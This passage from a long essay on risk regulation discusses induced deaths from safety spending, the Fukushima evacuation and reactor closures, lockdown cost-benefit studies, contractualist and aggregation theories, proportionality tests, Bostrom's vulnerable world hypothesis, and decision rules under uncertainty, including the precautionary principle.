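| Lost income causes no deaths | None | 0 | +7 |

The measure breaks even at about $143 million per induced death, which is only slightly above the highest published figure in the table.

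The indirect method avoids reverse causation, but it assumes that people know what their health spending achieves. If much of the spending they would cut does little good, the true figure is higher. It could also be far lower for the poor. Broughel and Viscusi cite an estimate that expansions of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, saved a life for every $327,000 to $867,000 spent. A measure whose cost left such people uninsured would cause far more than one death per $100 million.

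The amount of spending that leads to one death is even lower when a health service pays. British safety inspectors once found that oxygen pipelines in some hospitals fell short of industrial standards, and the staff replied that the repair money would save more lives if spent on patients. If the health service gains a healthy year for every £13,000, as Claxton and colleagues estimated, taking £400,000 from it loses about 30 healthy years, roughly as many as a death in middle age.

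Counting induced deaths doesn't change most decisions. The measure in the table costs $1 billion and saves seven lives before induced deaths are counted. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $70 million, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already reject it. Adding the induced deaths to that analysis would also count them twice, because the billion dollars already includes the health spending that people give up. The calculation is most useful where the law stops an agency from weighing money against lives, as it does for some American air and workplace standards. It also gives a reason for caution about the British factor of 10 for high risks to the public. If people spend a tenth of each extra pound on health, a measure that costs ten times the value of the lives it saves causes about as many deaths as it prevents.

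### The Fukushima evacuation

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan. The next day the government ordered everyone within 20 km to leave, and more than 150,000 people eventually moved. More than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after the evacuation, of causes such as hypothermia and kidney failure, according to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*. By March 2015 a newspaper had counted 1,232 deaths resulting from the evacuation.

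We can't tell from that count alone whether the evacuation was a mistake, because the people who left might have died of radiation if they had stayed. In *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation ... Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015) compared the risks of leaving and staying for three nursing homes 20 to 30 km from the plant. The government had told people there to stay indoors, but the homes chose to evacuate within two weeks. In the 90 days after the disaster, their residents died at about eight times the earlier rate. In homes in the nearby city of Soma, which did not evacuate, the rate rose about two and a half times.

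The table shows the total days of life lost in each group. Radiation doses are in millisieverts (mSv), and people typically receive two or three a year from natural sources.

| Cause of loss | 191 residents | 184 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuating on 22 March | 11,000 | Not measured |
| Radiation if they had waited until 20 June | 1.7 | 26 |
| Radiation if they had stayed and received 20 mSv | 100 | 1,000 |
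| Radiation if they had stayed and received 100 mSv | 530 | 5,300 |

Up to 880 of the 11,000 days may be due to the shock of the disaster itself. Even so, the residents lost about twenty times as much life by leaving as they would have lost from a dose of 100 mSv. Radiation was a much greater danger to the staff, who were younger and had more years in which to develop cancer, and the residents could not stay without them. For both groups together, leaving in March would have been worthwhile only if everyone expected a dose approaching 200 mSv.

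In March 2011 nobody could rule that out. The reactors were not under control, and the homes were running short of medicine. Murakami and colleagues say they do not blame the homes for leaving, and they have no estimate of how many residents a slower evacuation would have killed. But experts had known since the 1986 Chernobyl accident that evacuation itself carries health risks. Regardless of what happened at the reactors, planners could have arranged beforehand for frail people to travel with their carers and medical records to places that were ready for them.

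Keeping people away for years was a separate decision, which officials made with much better information about radiation levels. In *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (2017), Waddington, Thomas and colleagues assessed that decision with the J-value, which compares a measure's cost with the life expectancy it adds. They concluded that the benefits did not justify relocating 160,000 people long-term after Fukushima. After Chernobyl, they found relocation justified for between 26% and 62% of the roughly 115,000 people who left in 1986, but for none of the 220,000 who followed after 1990.

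The University of Bristol's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident* explains that relocation at Chernobyl passed the J-value test only for people who would otherwise lose about nine months of life. A plausible change in the assumed aversion to risk can double the spending that the J-value permits, which would cut the threshold to about four and a half months. The relocation after 1990 would still fail, because even the 900 people at greatest risk in that group stood to lose only three months. This result doesn't apply to short evacuations, which Thomas told The Japan Times could be a good idea.

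### Closing the reactors

Japan had stopped all its nuclear reactors by May 2012 and replaced them mostly with imported fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, asked whether people died because they used less heating. Before the accident, some regions got 44% of their electricity from nuclear power and others almost none, so prices rose 38% in the Tokyo region but only 15% in Chugoku, in western Japan. The study compared monthly deaths in 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014, allowing for each city's usual seasonal pattern and nationwide changes from month to month.

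When prices rose by 10%, households used about 3% less electricity, and freezing weather became deadlier. Neidell and colleagues attribute 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. This result still holds when they leave out either of the northern regions, where many people heat with kerosene or gas. The national total would be over 4,500 if the rest of Japan had the same weather and reacted the same way, but that is a rough extrapolation.

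The government also asked people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different savings targets and found that the campaigns increased deaths, mainly on very hot days when people turned off their air conditioning. According to the news site Context, the paper estimated 7,710 premature deaths a year. Neidell and colleagues found no clear effect of prices on deaths in hot weather, so the two studies seem to describe different harms.

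Judging the closure also requires counting the nuclear accidents it might have prevented. The national estimate for cold weather is about 1,100 deaths a year. The Fukushima accident may have killed about 1,360 people, counting 1,232 evacuation deaths and a projected 130 from radiation. To save lives on balance, the closure would have had to prevent an accident of that size almost every year, or one ten times as deadly about every twelve years. Japan had had one such accident in about 45 years of commercial nuclear power. Air pollution from the extra fossil fuel further weakens the case for the closure.

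The closure also provides a rough check on the figures for induced deaths. Replacing the nuclear power cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or $34 billion at the exchange rates of the time. At $100 million per induced death, that expense would cause about 340 deaths a year, fewer than a third of the 1,100. A measure that makes heating more expensive probably kills more people per dollar than one that makes everything slightly more expensive.

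Stopping reactors for inspection was reasonable in the spring of 2011, because engineers did not yet know whether other reactors had the same weaknesses as those at Fukushima. The case for keeping them shut got weaker with time. Officials had to approve each rise in electricity prices, and researchers already knew that cold weather kills. Nobody had estimated how many people would die because higher prices led them to use less heating, but the government could have made a rough forecast before the second winter. Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, but no others restarted until August 2015.

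### Child seats on aircraft

American rules let children under two fly on an adult's lap. Safety investigators have long wanted every child to have a separate seat with a restraint, which would require many families to buy another ticket. Some of them would drive instead, and driving is much more dangerous per mile.

Newman, Johnston and Grossman estimated in 2003 that such a requirement would prevent about 0.4 child deaths a year in air crashes. Extra deaths on the road would cancel out that benefit if somewhere between 5% and 10% of the families switched to driving. They also calculated that, even if nobody switched, each dollar added to the cost of a family's round trip would add $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death. A $200 ticket would raise the cost per death prevented to about $1.3 billion, although the true cost to society is lower when the seat would otherwise have been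 empty.

Officials could know nearly all of this in advance, because the death rates for flying and driving are well documented. They were unsure only how many families would switch, and the break-even share showed how much that mattered. Broughel and Viscusi cite a 2007 study which found that inconvenient airport security after the September 2001 attacks led more people to drive and increased road deaths. The Federal Aviation Administration decided against the requirement in 2005, citing the risk on the roads. If airlines gave small children free seats, families would have much less reason to drive.

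### Pandemic lockdowns

In the spring of 2020, many governments ordered people to stay at home to slow the spread of Covid-19. Researchers still disagree widely about how many lives these orders saved, mainly because they assume different things about what people would have done without them.

The best-known high estimate is from *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020). Flaxman and colleagues used recorded deaths to infer how fast the virus had spread in eleven countries, and compared this with a model in which it kept spreading at its initial rate. The difference was about 3.1 million deaths by early May. This estimate attributes the whole slowdown to government measures, including those short of a lockdown, although frightened people would have avoided each other anyway.

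*Did Lockdowns Work?* (2023), by Herby, Jonung and Hanke, gives one of the lowest estimates. It pooled studies comparing places with stricter and looser rules, and concluded that the average lockdown in spring 2020 reduced Covid deaths by 3.2% compared with official advice alone, or about 6,000 fewer deaths in Europe. A second group of studies in the same review gave 10.7%, or about 23,000 fewer deaths. Critics object to how the review selected and weighted studies. Such comparisons can also miss part of the benefit, because a lockdown in one place protects its neighbours and may persuade them to be careful too.

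Goolsbee and Syverson measured voluntary caution more directly in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021). They used phone records to track visits to more than two million American businesses, and compared nearby places under different orders. Visits fell by 60%, but the orders explained only 7 percentage points of that. On this evidence, 3.1 million is far too high an estimate of what the orders achieved. But the lowest figures may be too low. Born, Dietrich and Müller, in *The lockdown effect* (2021), compared Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, with a weighted average of similar European countries that did. They estimated that a nine-week lockdown would have reduced Swedish deaths in the first half of 2020 by 38%, or roughly 2,000 people.

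If people would mostly have stayed at home anyway, the orders saved fewer lives but also did less damage to the economy. An analyst who credits lockdowns with saving only a few thousand lives should not also blame them for the whole recession. In a 2020 study of the British lockdown, Miles, Stedman and Heald's lowest estimate of the cost was 40% above their highest estimate of the benefits. They valued a healthy year of life at £30,000, the upper end of the range that the health service used for new drugs. At the £70,000 that the UK government uses elsewhere, the benefits would have exceeded the costs in their most favourable case, but not in their less favourable cases, where the costs had been more than five times the benefits.

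Lost income, delayed medical care and missed schooling can all shorten lives too. At $100 million per induced death, a lockdown that cost a country $1 trillion would eventually cause about 10,000 deaths through lost income alone. It would pass a simple count of lives if it saved 100,000 people but not if it saved 5,000. (The next section takes up the loss of liberty.)

In March 2020 governments could see hospitals in northern Italy running out of room. Researchers at Imperial College London had projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody took precautions, a scenario they called unlikely. But ministers had little evidence of how careful people would be without orders. By the summer they had phone data showing that many people had stayed at home before any order, which weakened the case for repeating the strictest rules. In November vaccine trials succeeded, which strengthened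 the case for short restrictions, because people who avoided infection for a few more months could then be vaccinated.

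## When may a severe burden be placed on some people for the safety of others?

In September 2020, students at Manchester Metropolitan University had to stay inside their accommodation to slow the spread of Covid-19. Most were too young to be in much danger from the virus, so they gave up their freedom of movement mainly to protect older people. John and Curran (2021) use the case in *Costa, cancer and coronavirus* to ask how a government may trade one group's interests against another's. Even if the confinement saved far more life than it took, that would not explain to a student why she in particular had to bear the burden. Her complaint is stronger because she lost liberty and not just money, and it would be stronger still if nobody could compensate her later.

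Suppose that confining 1,000 people for a month would spare 10 million people a one-in-a-million risk of death each. The measure would prevent 10 expected deaths and require about 83 person-years of confinement. If each death would take away 40 years of life, the measure would save 400 years. Judged by these totals, it is worth it even if a month of confinement is as bad as losing a month of life.

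### Could the winners pay the losers?

Almost every policy makes somebody worse off, so economists need a way to call a policy an improvement without everyone's agreement. They usually use the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay the compensation.

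At $10 million per statistical life, each of the 10 million people would pay $10 to escape the risk. Together they would pay $100 million, or $100,000 for each of the 1,000 people confined. If each confined person would accept $60,000 for the month, the measure passes with $40 million to spare. The confined people have little left to complain about if the people protected actually pay them, but it doesn't help them if the money could have been paid and wasn't.

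Money cannot make up for some losses. Early in the pandemic, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador closed its border to most non-residents. Kim Taylor, who lived in Nova Scotia, asked for an exemption to attend her mother's burial. *Supreme Court of Canada Releases Historic Decision on Mobility Rights* (2026), published by the civil liberties group BCCLA, reports that officials refused at first and approved a second request only after the burial. Death is the extreme case, because no sum is enough to make most people accept certain death. If a loss is valued by what the victim would accept for it, a safety measure that is sure to kill a known person fails the compensation test however many others it saves.

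The test also gives less weight to poor people's losses. Suppose officials could get the same protection by confining 1,000 people in either of two districts, one with average incomes and one where people earn a quarter as much. For the same hardship, people in the poor district might accept $15,000 each in compensation, while people in the average district might accept $60,000. Plain cost-benefit analysis would then favor confining the poor district, because the total loss would be $45 million lower. Distributional weights correct this by multiplying each person's gains and losses by how much an extra dollar matters to them. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, and wealth is proportional to income, a dollar matters four times as much in the poor district, so the $15,000 loss counts the same as the $60,000 one. Adler, Bradley and colleagues, in *How to Balance Lives and Livelihoods in a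 Pandemic*, describe a more thorough alternative called social welfare analysis, which starts from the effects on each person's wellbeing and doesn't convert them into money.

### Adding harms up or comparing complaints

These methods all add up benefits and harms across people, whether or not they weight them. Philosophers call this full aggregation, and its best-known form is utilitarianism. It implies that enough small benefits to many people can outweigh any harm to one person.

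The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives an example meant to make full aggregation hard to accept. An engineer's arm is trapped in the machinery broadcasting the World Cup final, and the only way to save it is to stop the transmission, which would annoy a billion viewers for fifteen minutes. With enough viewers, full aggregation requires leaving the engineer there. Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, holds that an action is right only if people could justify it to each individual it affects. This means comparing the strongest complaint any one person would have under each option and choosing the option where that complaint is weakest. No viewer would lose more than fifteen minutes of football, so the broadcast must stop. The underlying thought is that a person can accept pain now for her own benefit later, but one person's benefit doesn't compensate another for her pain.

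Taken strictly, this would also mean saving one person from death rather than a million from paralysis. Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve, among others, defend a middle position called limited aggregation. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) observes that many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than one from death, but would save one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. *On Limited Aggregation* sets out his rule in steps. A person's claim to help is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. One then adds up the claims that count on each side and satisfies those with the greatest total strength.

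The rule matches common judgements, but Joe Horton has pointed out that some versions give odd results. They can favour one group over another in each of two separate choices, yet favour the two losing groups when the choices are combined. Hart replies in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that this problem does not defeat the view.

In *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods*, Bognar raises a difficulty closer to policy. Suppose a strict lockdown saves old people from a loss of 5 units of wellbeing but takes 0.1 units a year from each young person for 49 years. One year's loss looks too trivial to set against a death, yet over a lifetime it comes to 4.9 units. Contractualists don't object to adding up losses within one life, so they can count the full 4.9. That seems the right way to measure a recurring burden, but it means that an official can't dismiss a loss just because it is small.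 She has to estimate how long it will last and what it adds up to, which is much of the work that cost-benefit analysts do.

### Prospects or outcomes

Contractualists also have to decide whether to compare people's complaints before anyone acts or afterwards. Beforehand, each of the 10 million people in the confinement case faces a one-in-a-million risk of death, which shortens the life of someone with 40 years left by 21 minutes on average. A month of confinement is plainly worse than that, so the measure is unjustified, and it would be even if it protected 10 billion people. If contractualists compare complaints afterwards, they will almost certainly have to weigh confinement against someone's death, because the chance that at least one person dies without the measure is more than 99.99%.

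| Approach | What one compares | Confine the 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | 83 person-years of confinement with 10 expected deaths | Yes |
| Contractualism, prospects | One month's confinement with a one-in-a-million risk | No |
| Contractualism, outcomes | One month's confinement with one death | Yes |
| Limited aggregation, prospects | One month's confinement with risks too small to count | No |
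| Limited aggregation, outcomes | 10 deaths with 1,000 months of confinement, if those count at all | Yes |

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends comparing prospects. In his main example, as Rüger (2018) presents it in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine is certain to save every child but will paralyse one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the safe one 8. Anyone choosing for a single child, and caring only about her, would pick the risky one. Frick argues that the same reasoning holds for each of the million, so the risky vaccine is right for all of them, although about 1,000 will die. Comparing outcomes favours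 the safe vaccine, despite the million paralysed legs, because one death is worse than one paralysed leg. Scanlon has since switched to comparing prospects and credits Frick's argument.

Comparing outcomes would also forbid ordinary activities such as driving. Road traffic is sure to kill somebody, and that person's complaint is stronger than any one driver's complaint about having to walk. Fried's *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015) argues that most contractualist principles are really forms of aggregation, and that the rest would forbid all action if people applied them to ordinary risks.

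The main reply to Frick comes from Rüger, who imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must choose whether he shoots at the weakest box, which will kill the hostage inside, or at the other 25, which will leave those hostages disfigured, with a wellbeing of 9.5 on the same scale. If you can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists of both kinds say you should save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has an expected wellbeing of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weakest box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. So if you compare prospects, you should let him kill the hostage in the weakest box. Rüger finds it absurd that making the glass opaque could change the answer, and objects that the view now requires sacrificing a life to spare many people a much smaller harm.

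A defender can answer that every hostage would ask you to do it. That answer has some force, but the reasoning is dangerous in policy because officials could make a measure acceptable by not finding out whom it will kill.

Frick's vaccine argument is also of little direct use in the confinement case, where the confined people bear the burden and others get the benefit. In such conflicts, he relies on the principle that someone facing certain harm has a stronger claim than someone facing a small risk of the same harm. He would rescue one trapped miner from certain death rather than cut the risk for 100 others from 3% to 1%, although cutting the risk would prevent two expected deaths. But he concedes that the principle goes too far when there are 1,000 other miners and 20 expected deaths, and that the total loss of life must then matter too. Someone who would let a miner die to reduce the total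 loss of life could hardly refuse to confine 1,000 people for a month to prevent 10 deaths.

How officials choose whom to confine can also change the answer. Suppose they draw the 1,000 by lot from the 10 million. Each person then has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a month's confinement, or a little over 4 minutes on average, in exchange for 21 minutes of life. Before the draw, everyone has reason to vote for the measure. A quarantine law passed before anyone knows who will be exposed to the infection works in much the same way. I think the best justification for placing a heavy burden on a few people is that each of them would have accepted the rule beforehand for their own sake. This justification fails if the draw is unfair, for instance because the law in practice always confines people in crowded housing.

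### People who endanger others

John and Curran think it should matter where a risk comes from, which the discussion so far has not considered. They imagine a law that forces women between 50 and 70 to have breast cancer screening every two years, and suppose that it passes a cost-benefit test even after analysts count the compulsion as a cost. The law still seems wrong, because a woman who skips screening endangers nobody else. An infectious person does endanger others, so they may restrain her in self-defence, as they may restrain someone waving a knife.

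If the 1,000 people in the confinement case are themselves the source of the danger, each has a 1% chance of killing someone during the month. Few people would claim a right to take that chance, so confinement is much easier to justify for carriers than for bystanders. Comparing prospects has a serious weakness here. It hides this difference, because each carrier adds only one in a billion to any other person's risk.

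John and Curran go further and start from a strict lockdown for everyone, since anyone in a pandemic might be infectious. They then ask which exceptions people could justify to each other. Bognar objects that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, and that it would close kindergartens permanently because small children are always passing on colds. He is right that we must first consider how large the danger is. Self-defence justifies much stronger measures against a person with a 1% chance of killing someone than against a child with a cold, even though both are possible carriers.

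### The proportionality test

Courts seldom choose between these theories. Many of them use a proportionality test instead, and writers on public-health ethics recommend similar conditions. A government that restricts a right must show that:

1. its aim is legitimate and important enough;
2. the measure actually helps to achieve the aim;
3. no less restrictive measure would do the job;
4. the benefits outweigh the harm to the people restricted.

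Canadian judges call this the *Oakes* test, after a 1986 decision, and Adjara (2026), in *Mobility, emergencies, constitutional limits*, discusses its use in Kim Taylor's case. Taylor challenged the travel ban in court, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in February 2026. Her case was the court's first constitutional challenge to a pandemic emergency measure, according to York University's *Travel Bans in Taylor v Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026). National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Newfoundland and Labrador's COVID-era restrictions* reports that the judges disagreed about which of her mobility rights the ban had violated but agreed that the province had justified it. According to the court's *Case in Brief* (2026), the majority's reasons were that cases and deaths were rising, scientists knew little about the virus, and the province had to act quickly. Those reasons apply to the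 spring of 2020, and a government would need better ones to keep such a ban for years.

The third condition is the main difference between this test and a comparison of totals. If daily testing would prevent 9 of the 10 deaths in the confinement case without locking anyone up, adding confinement would prevent one more death, worth $10 million, at a cost of $60 million to the people confined. Confinement looked good only because its supporters compared it with doing nothing. An economist who compared the added benefit and cost of each step would find the same mistake, but the legal test requires the government to look for the alternative.

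The test also gives extra weight to liberty. Bognar compares a lax policy with a strict one that does slightly less total harm, and argues that a government may still prefer the lax policy because it restricts people less. The British rule of gross disproportion gives extra weight to safety instead. The two are compatible because a company that creates a risk and must pay to reduce it has a weaker complaint than a person whom the state locks up for someone else's protection.

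Under the fourth condition, judges still have to decide the hardest question, which is how many months of confinement a life is worth. None of the theories above provides an agreed figure. But the test does give the people who bear the burden a record of reasons they can challenge.

### Surveillance as the price of survival

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) describes a case where the burden would fall on everyone and might never end. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people.

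His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Three things define that condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
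- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

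Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds them incomplete. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, and halving the number of would-be destroyers would achieve little if one person is enough to cause the destruction. A general remedy would need policing good enough to catch almost anyone preparing mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to stop states from racing or attacking each other. He pictures a form of policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output.

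Money is the smallest part of the burden such surveillance would impose. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion and let a majority impose its views on every part of life. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Waiting until the danger is obvious may not be possible, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. But if the system is built in advance and left on standby, the next ruler could also switch it on.

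He offers some answers. Designers could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone sees a recording, and a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. He reaches no overall verdict. The physicist Michael Nielsen is more doubtful. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he takes the hypothesis seriously but says it is not at all clear that the benefits of such a regime outweigh its drawbacks. He suspects there are other solutions, and proposes research on surveillance with strong guarantees that it will protect existing liberties as well as detect catastrophic threats.

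The aim is as important as any, but the collars are far from meeting the third condition of the proportionality test. Bostrom himself suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers. A government that wanted collars for everyone would have to show that such steps were not enough.

The balance also depends on how bad a permanent tyranny would be. Suppose, for illustration, that universal surveillance and a world government would cut the chance of devastation from 10% to 2% but create a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. They would be worth having if the two outcomes were equally bad, but not if the tyranny were twice as bad. The tyranny could well be worse than the devastation, because Bostrom's threshold for devastation includes disasters from which civilisation could recover. Losing 15% of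 humanity would be the worst event in history, but the survivors could rebuild. Nobody could rebuild after a truly permanent tyranny, so it would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

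## How should one decide when the probabilities are guesses?

The 10% chance of devastation in the surveillance example was an illustration, and nobody has a reliable figure to replace it. Insurers can price coverage for factory fires because thousands of factories have burned down, but there are no such records for a technology that hasn't been invented. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight proposed the word "risk" for cases where people can put numbers on the odds and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't. *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2012) applies this distinction to environmental law. Economists also call uncertainty about the probabilities "ambiguity". The article *‘We simply do not know’* distinguishes ambiguity from ignorance, in which people don't know what kinds of harm they face.

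Most people dislike ambiguity. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. When there is a prize for drawing red, many people choose the urn with the known mix, and they choose it again when the prize is for black. No guess about the other urn can justify both choices, because red and black can't each make up less than half of its balls.

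One way to deal with ambiguity is to turn it into an ordinary probability. An official who thinks the chance of some danger could be anything from 0 to 30%, with every value equally likely, can act on the average, which is 15%. But she may have no better reason to weight the values equally than to weight them some other way, in which case the 15% comes from her method rather than from evidence. Some decision theorists therefore prefer rules that don't need probabilities.

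### Deciding without probabilities

Suppose a measure costs 10 whether or not a danger is real. Without it, the loss is 100 if the danger is real and 0 if it isn't.

| | Loss if danger is real | Loss if it is not | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the measure | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 |

By expected value, the measure is worth adopting if the danger's probability is above 10%. Expected utility lowers that threshold for someone who is risk-averse. If her total wealth is 200 and her utility, like that of the household in the first section, is −1 divided by her wealth, she should adopt the measure if the probability is above about 5%.

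The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that means adopting the measure, because its worst outcome is a loss of 10, while the worst outcome of doing nothing is a loss of 100. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice for the actual situation. Doing nothing has a regret of 90 if the danger is real, and adopting the measure has a regret of 10 if it isn't, so this rule also favours the measure.

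Neither rule depends on whether the danger has a 50% chance or a one-in-a-billion chance of being real. A follower of maximin would pay anything up to 100 for the measure, while a follower of minimax regret would pay at most 50, which is also the most that expected value would justify if the danger had a 50% chance of being real.

Now suppose the measure could backfire. In that case, adopting it leads to a total loss of 110, and doing nothing costs nothing.

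| | Danger is real | No danger | Measure backfires | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the measure | 10 | 10 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 |

Both rules now reject the measure, however unlikely the backfire is. Expected value favours it if the danger is more than 10 percentage points likelier than the backfire. With a 30% chance of danger and a 1% chance of backfire, the expected loss is 11 with the measure and 30 without it. If the loss from a backfire were 99 instead of 110, maximin would favour the measure again. Almost any serious measure could go badly wrong somehow, so a person using maximin can often reach either answer by choosing which possibilities to list.

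Farber recommends a compromise called α-maxmin, in which an official takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, with a weight of α on the worst. Suppose one credible model puts the expected harm at $1 billion, another puts it at $10 billion, and nobody can say which is right. An official with an α of 0.7 would treat the harm as $7.3 billion. Farber likes the method because politicians can understand the questions involved: what the best and worst plausible outcomes are, and how pessimistic to be in balancing them. But the method still relies on a rough judgement of probability, because someone has to decide which outcomes are plausible enough to count.

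In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. He finds it attractive in four situations. In two of them, the worst case is so bad, given its probability, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also support eliminating it. The other two are when officials cannot assign probabilities at all and when very bad outcomes are more likely than usual.

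### The precautionary principle

Governments seldom mention maximin, but many have endorsed the precautionary principle. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when damage might be serious or irreversible. This is hard to disagree with, because an uncertain harm still has an expected size, and officials must still consider the cost to judge whether a measure is cost-effective.

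Environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went much further. They called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. They also wanted the activity's proponents to bear the burden of proof. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that this strong form isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage.

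Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the principle's strong form "leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so the principle forbids them all. For example, it would have forbidden Japan both to run its reactors, which risked another accident, and to close them, which raised electricity prices and probably killed people in cold weather.

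Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more than missed gains, so they worry about what a new drug might do and less about the patients who go without it. Many also assume that nature is safe. People fear plane crashes, which are easy to picture, and pay little attention to heat waves.

Defenders of the strong precautionary principle reply that Sunstein has misread its purpose. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, treats it as a rule that firms must show their products are safe, which gives them a reason to research the risks. Regulators already keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, and the result isn't paralysis. Sunstein can fairly answer that some patients will die waiting. Putting the burden of proof on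 firms is therefore easiest to defend where delay does little harm and the firm can find out about the danger more cheaply than anyone else can.

The psychological argument can also support the principle. According to Farber, some supporters think the principle corrects people's mistakes about probability. Sunstein himself cites a collection of cases, including asbestos, in which governments reacted too slowly to real dangers. Those cases show that regulators can err by waiting, but a list of neglected dangers can't show how often precautions were unnecessary.

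Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophic dangers to which officials cannot assign probabilities. He thinks they may do best to identify the worst cases and choose the option that eliminates the worst of them. This works well in the first table above, where the measure costs only 10. It is much less helpful when the measure could itself cause a catastrophe or would mean giving up enormous benefits.

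### When the calculation may be wrong

Sometimes experts do have a probability, and it is extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why people shouldn't take such a number at face value. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument, and write *P*(*X* | *A*) for the probability of *X* given *A*. Then

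*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Suppose the argument has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of the catastrophe. The total is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

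A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but a risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it could rise by far more. For larger risks the correction usually matters less, though it isn't always negligible. In HSE's example of the chemical plant, engineers put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year. If there is a 1% chance that their analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the overall chance roughly doubles, and so does the £93,000 that HSE would expect the company to spend.

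Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers escape retraction. The mistake can lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin thought the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 its American designers expected, because they had left out the contribution of one kind of lithium. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

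The best-known dispute of this kind is about particle colliders. Physicists considered whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might produce "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. They noted that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space without destroying the stars we see, and calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%.

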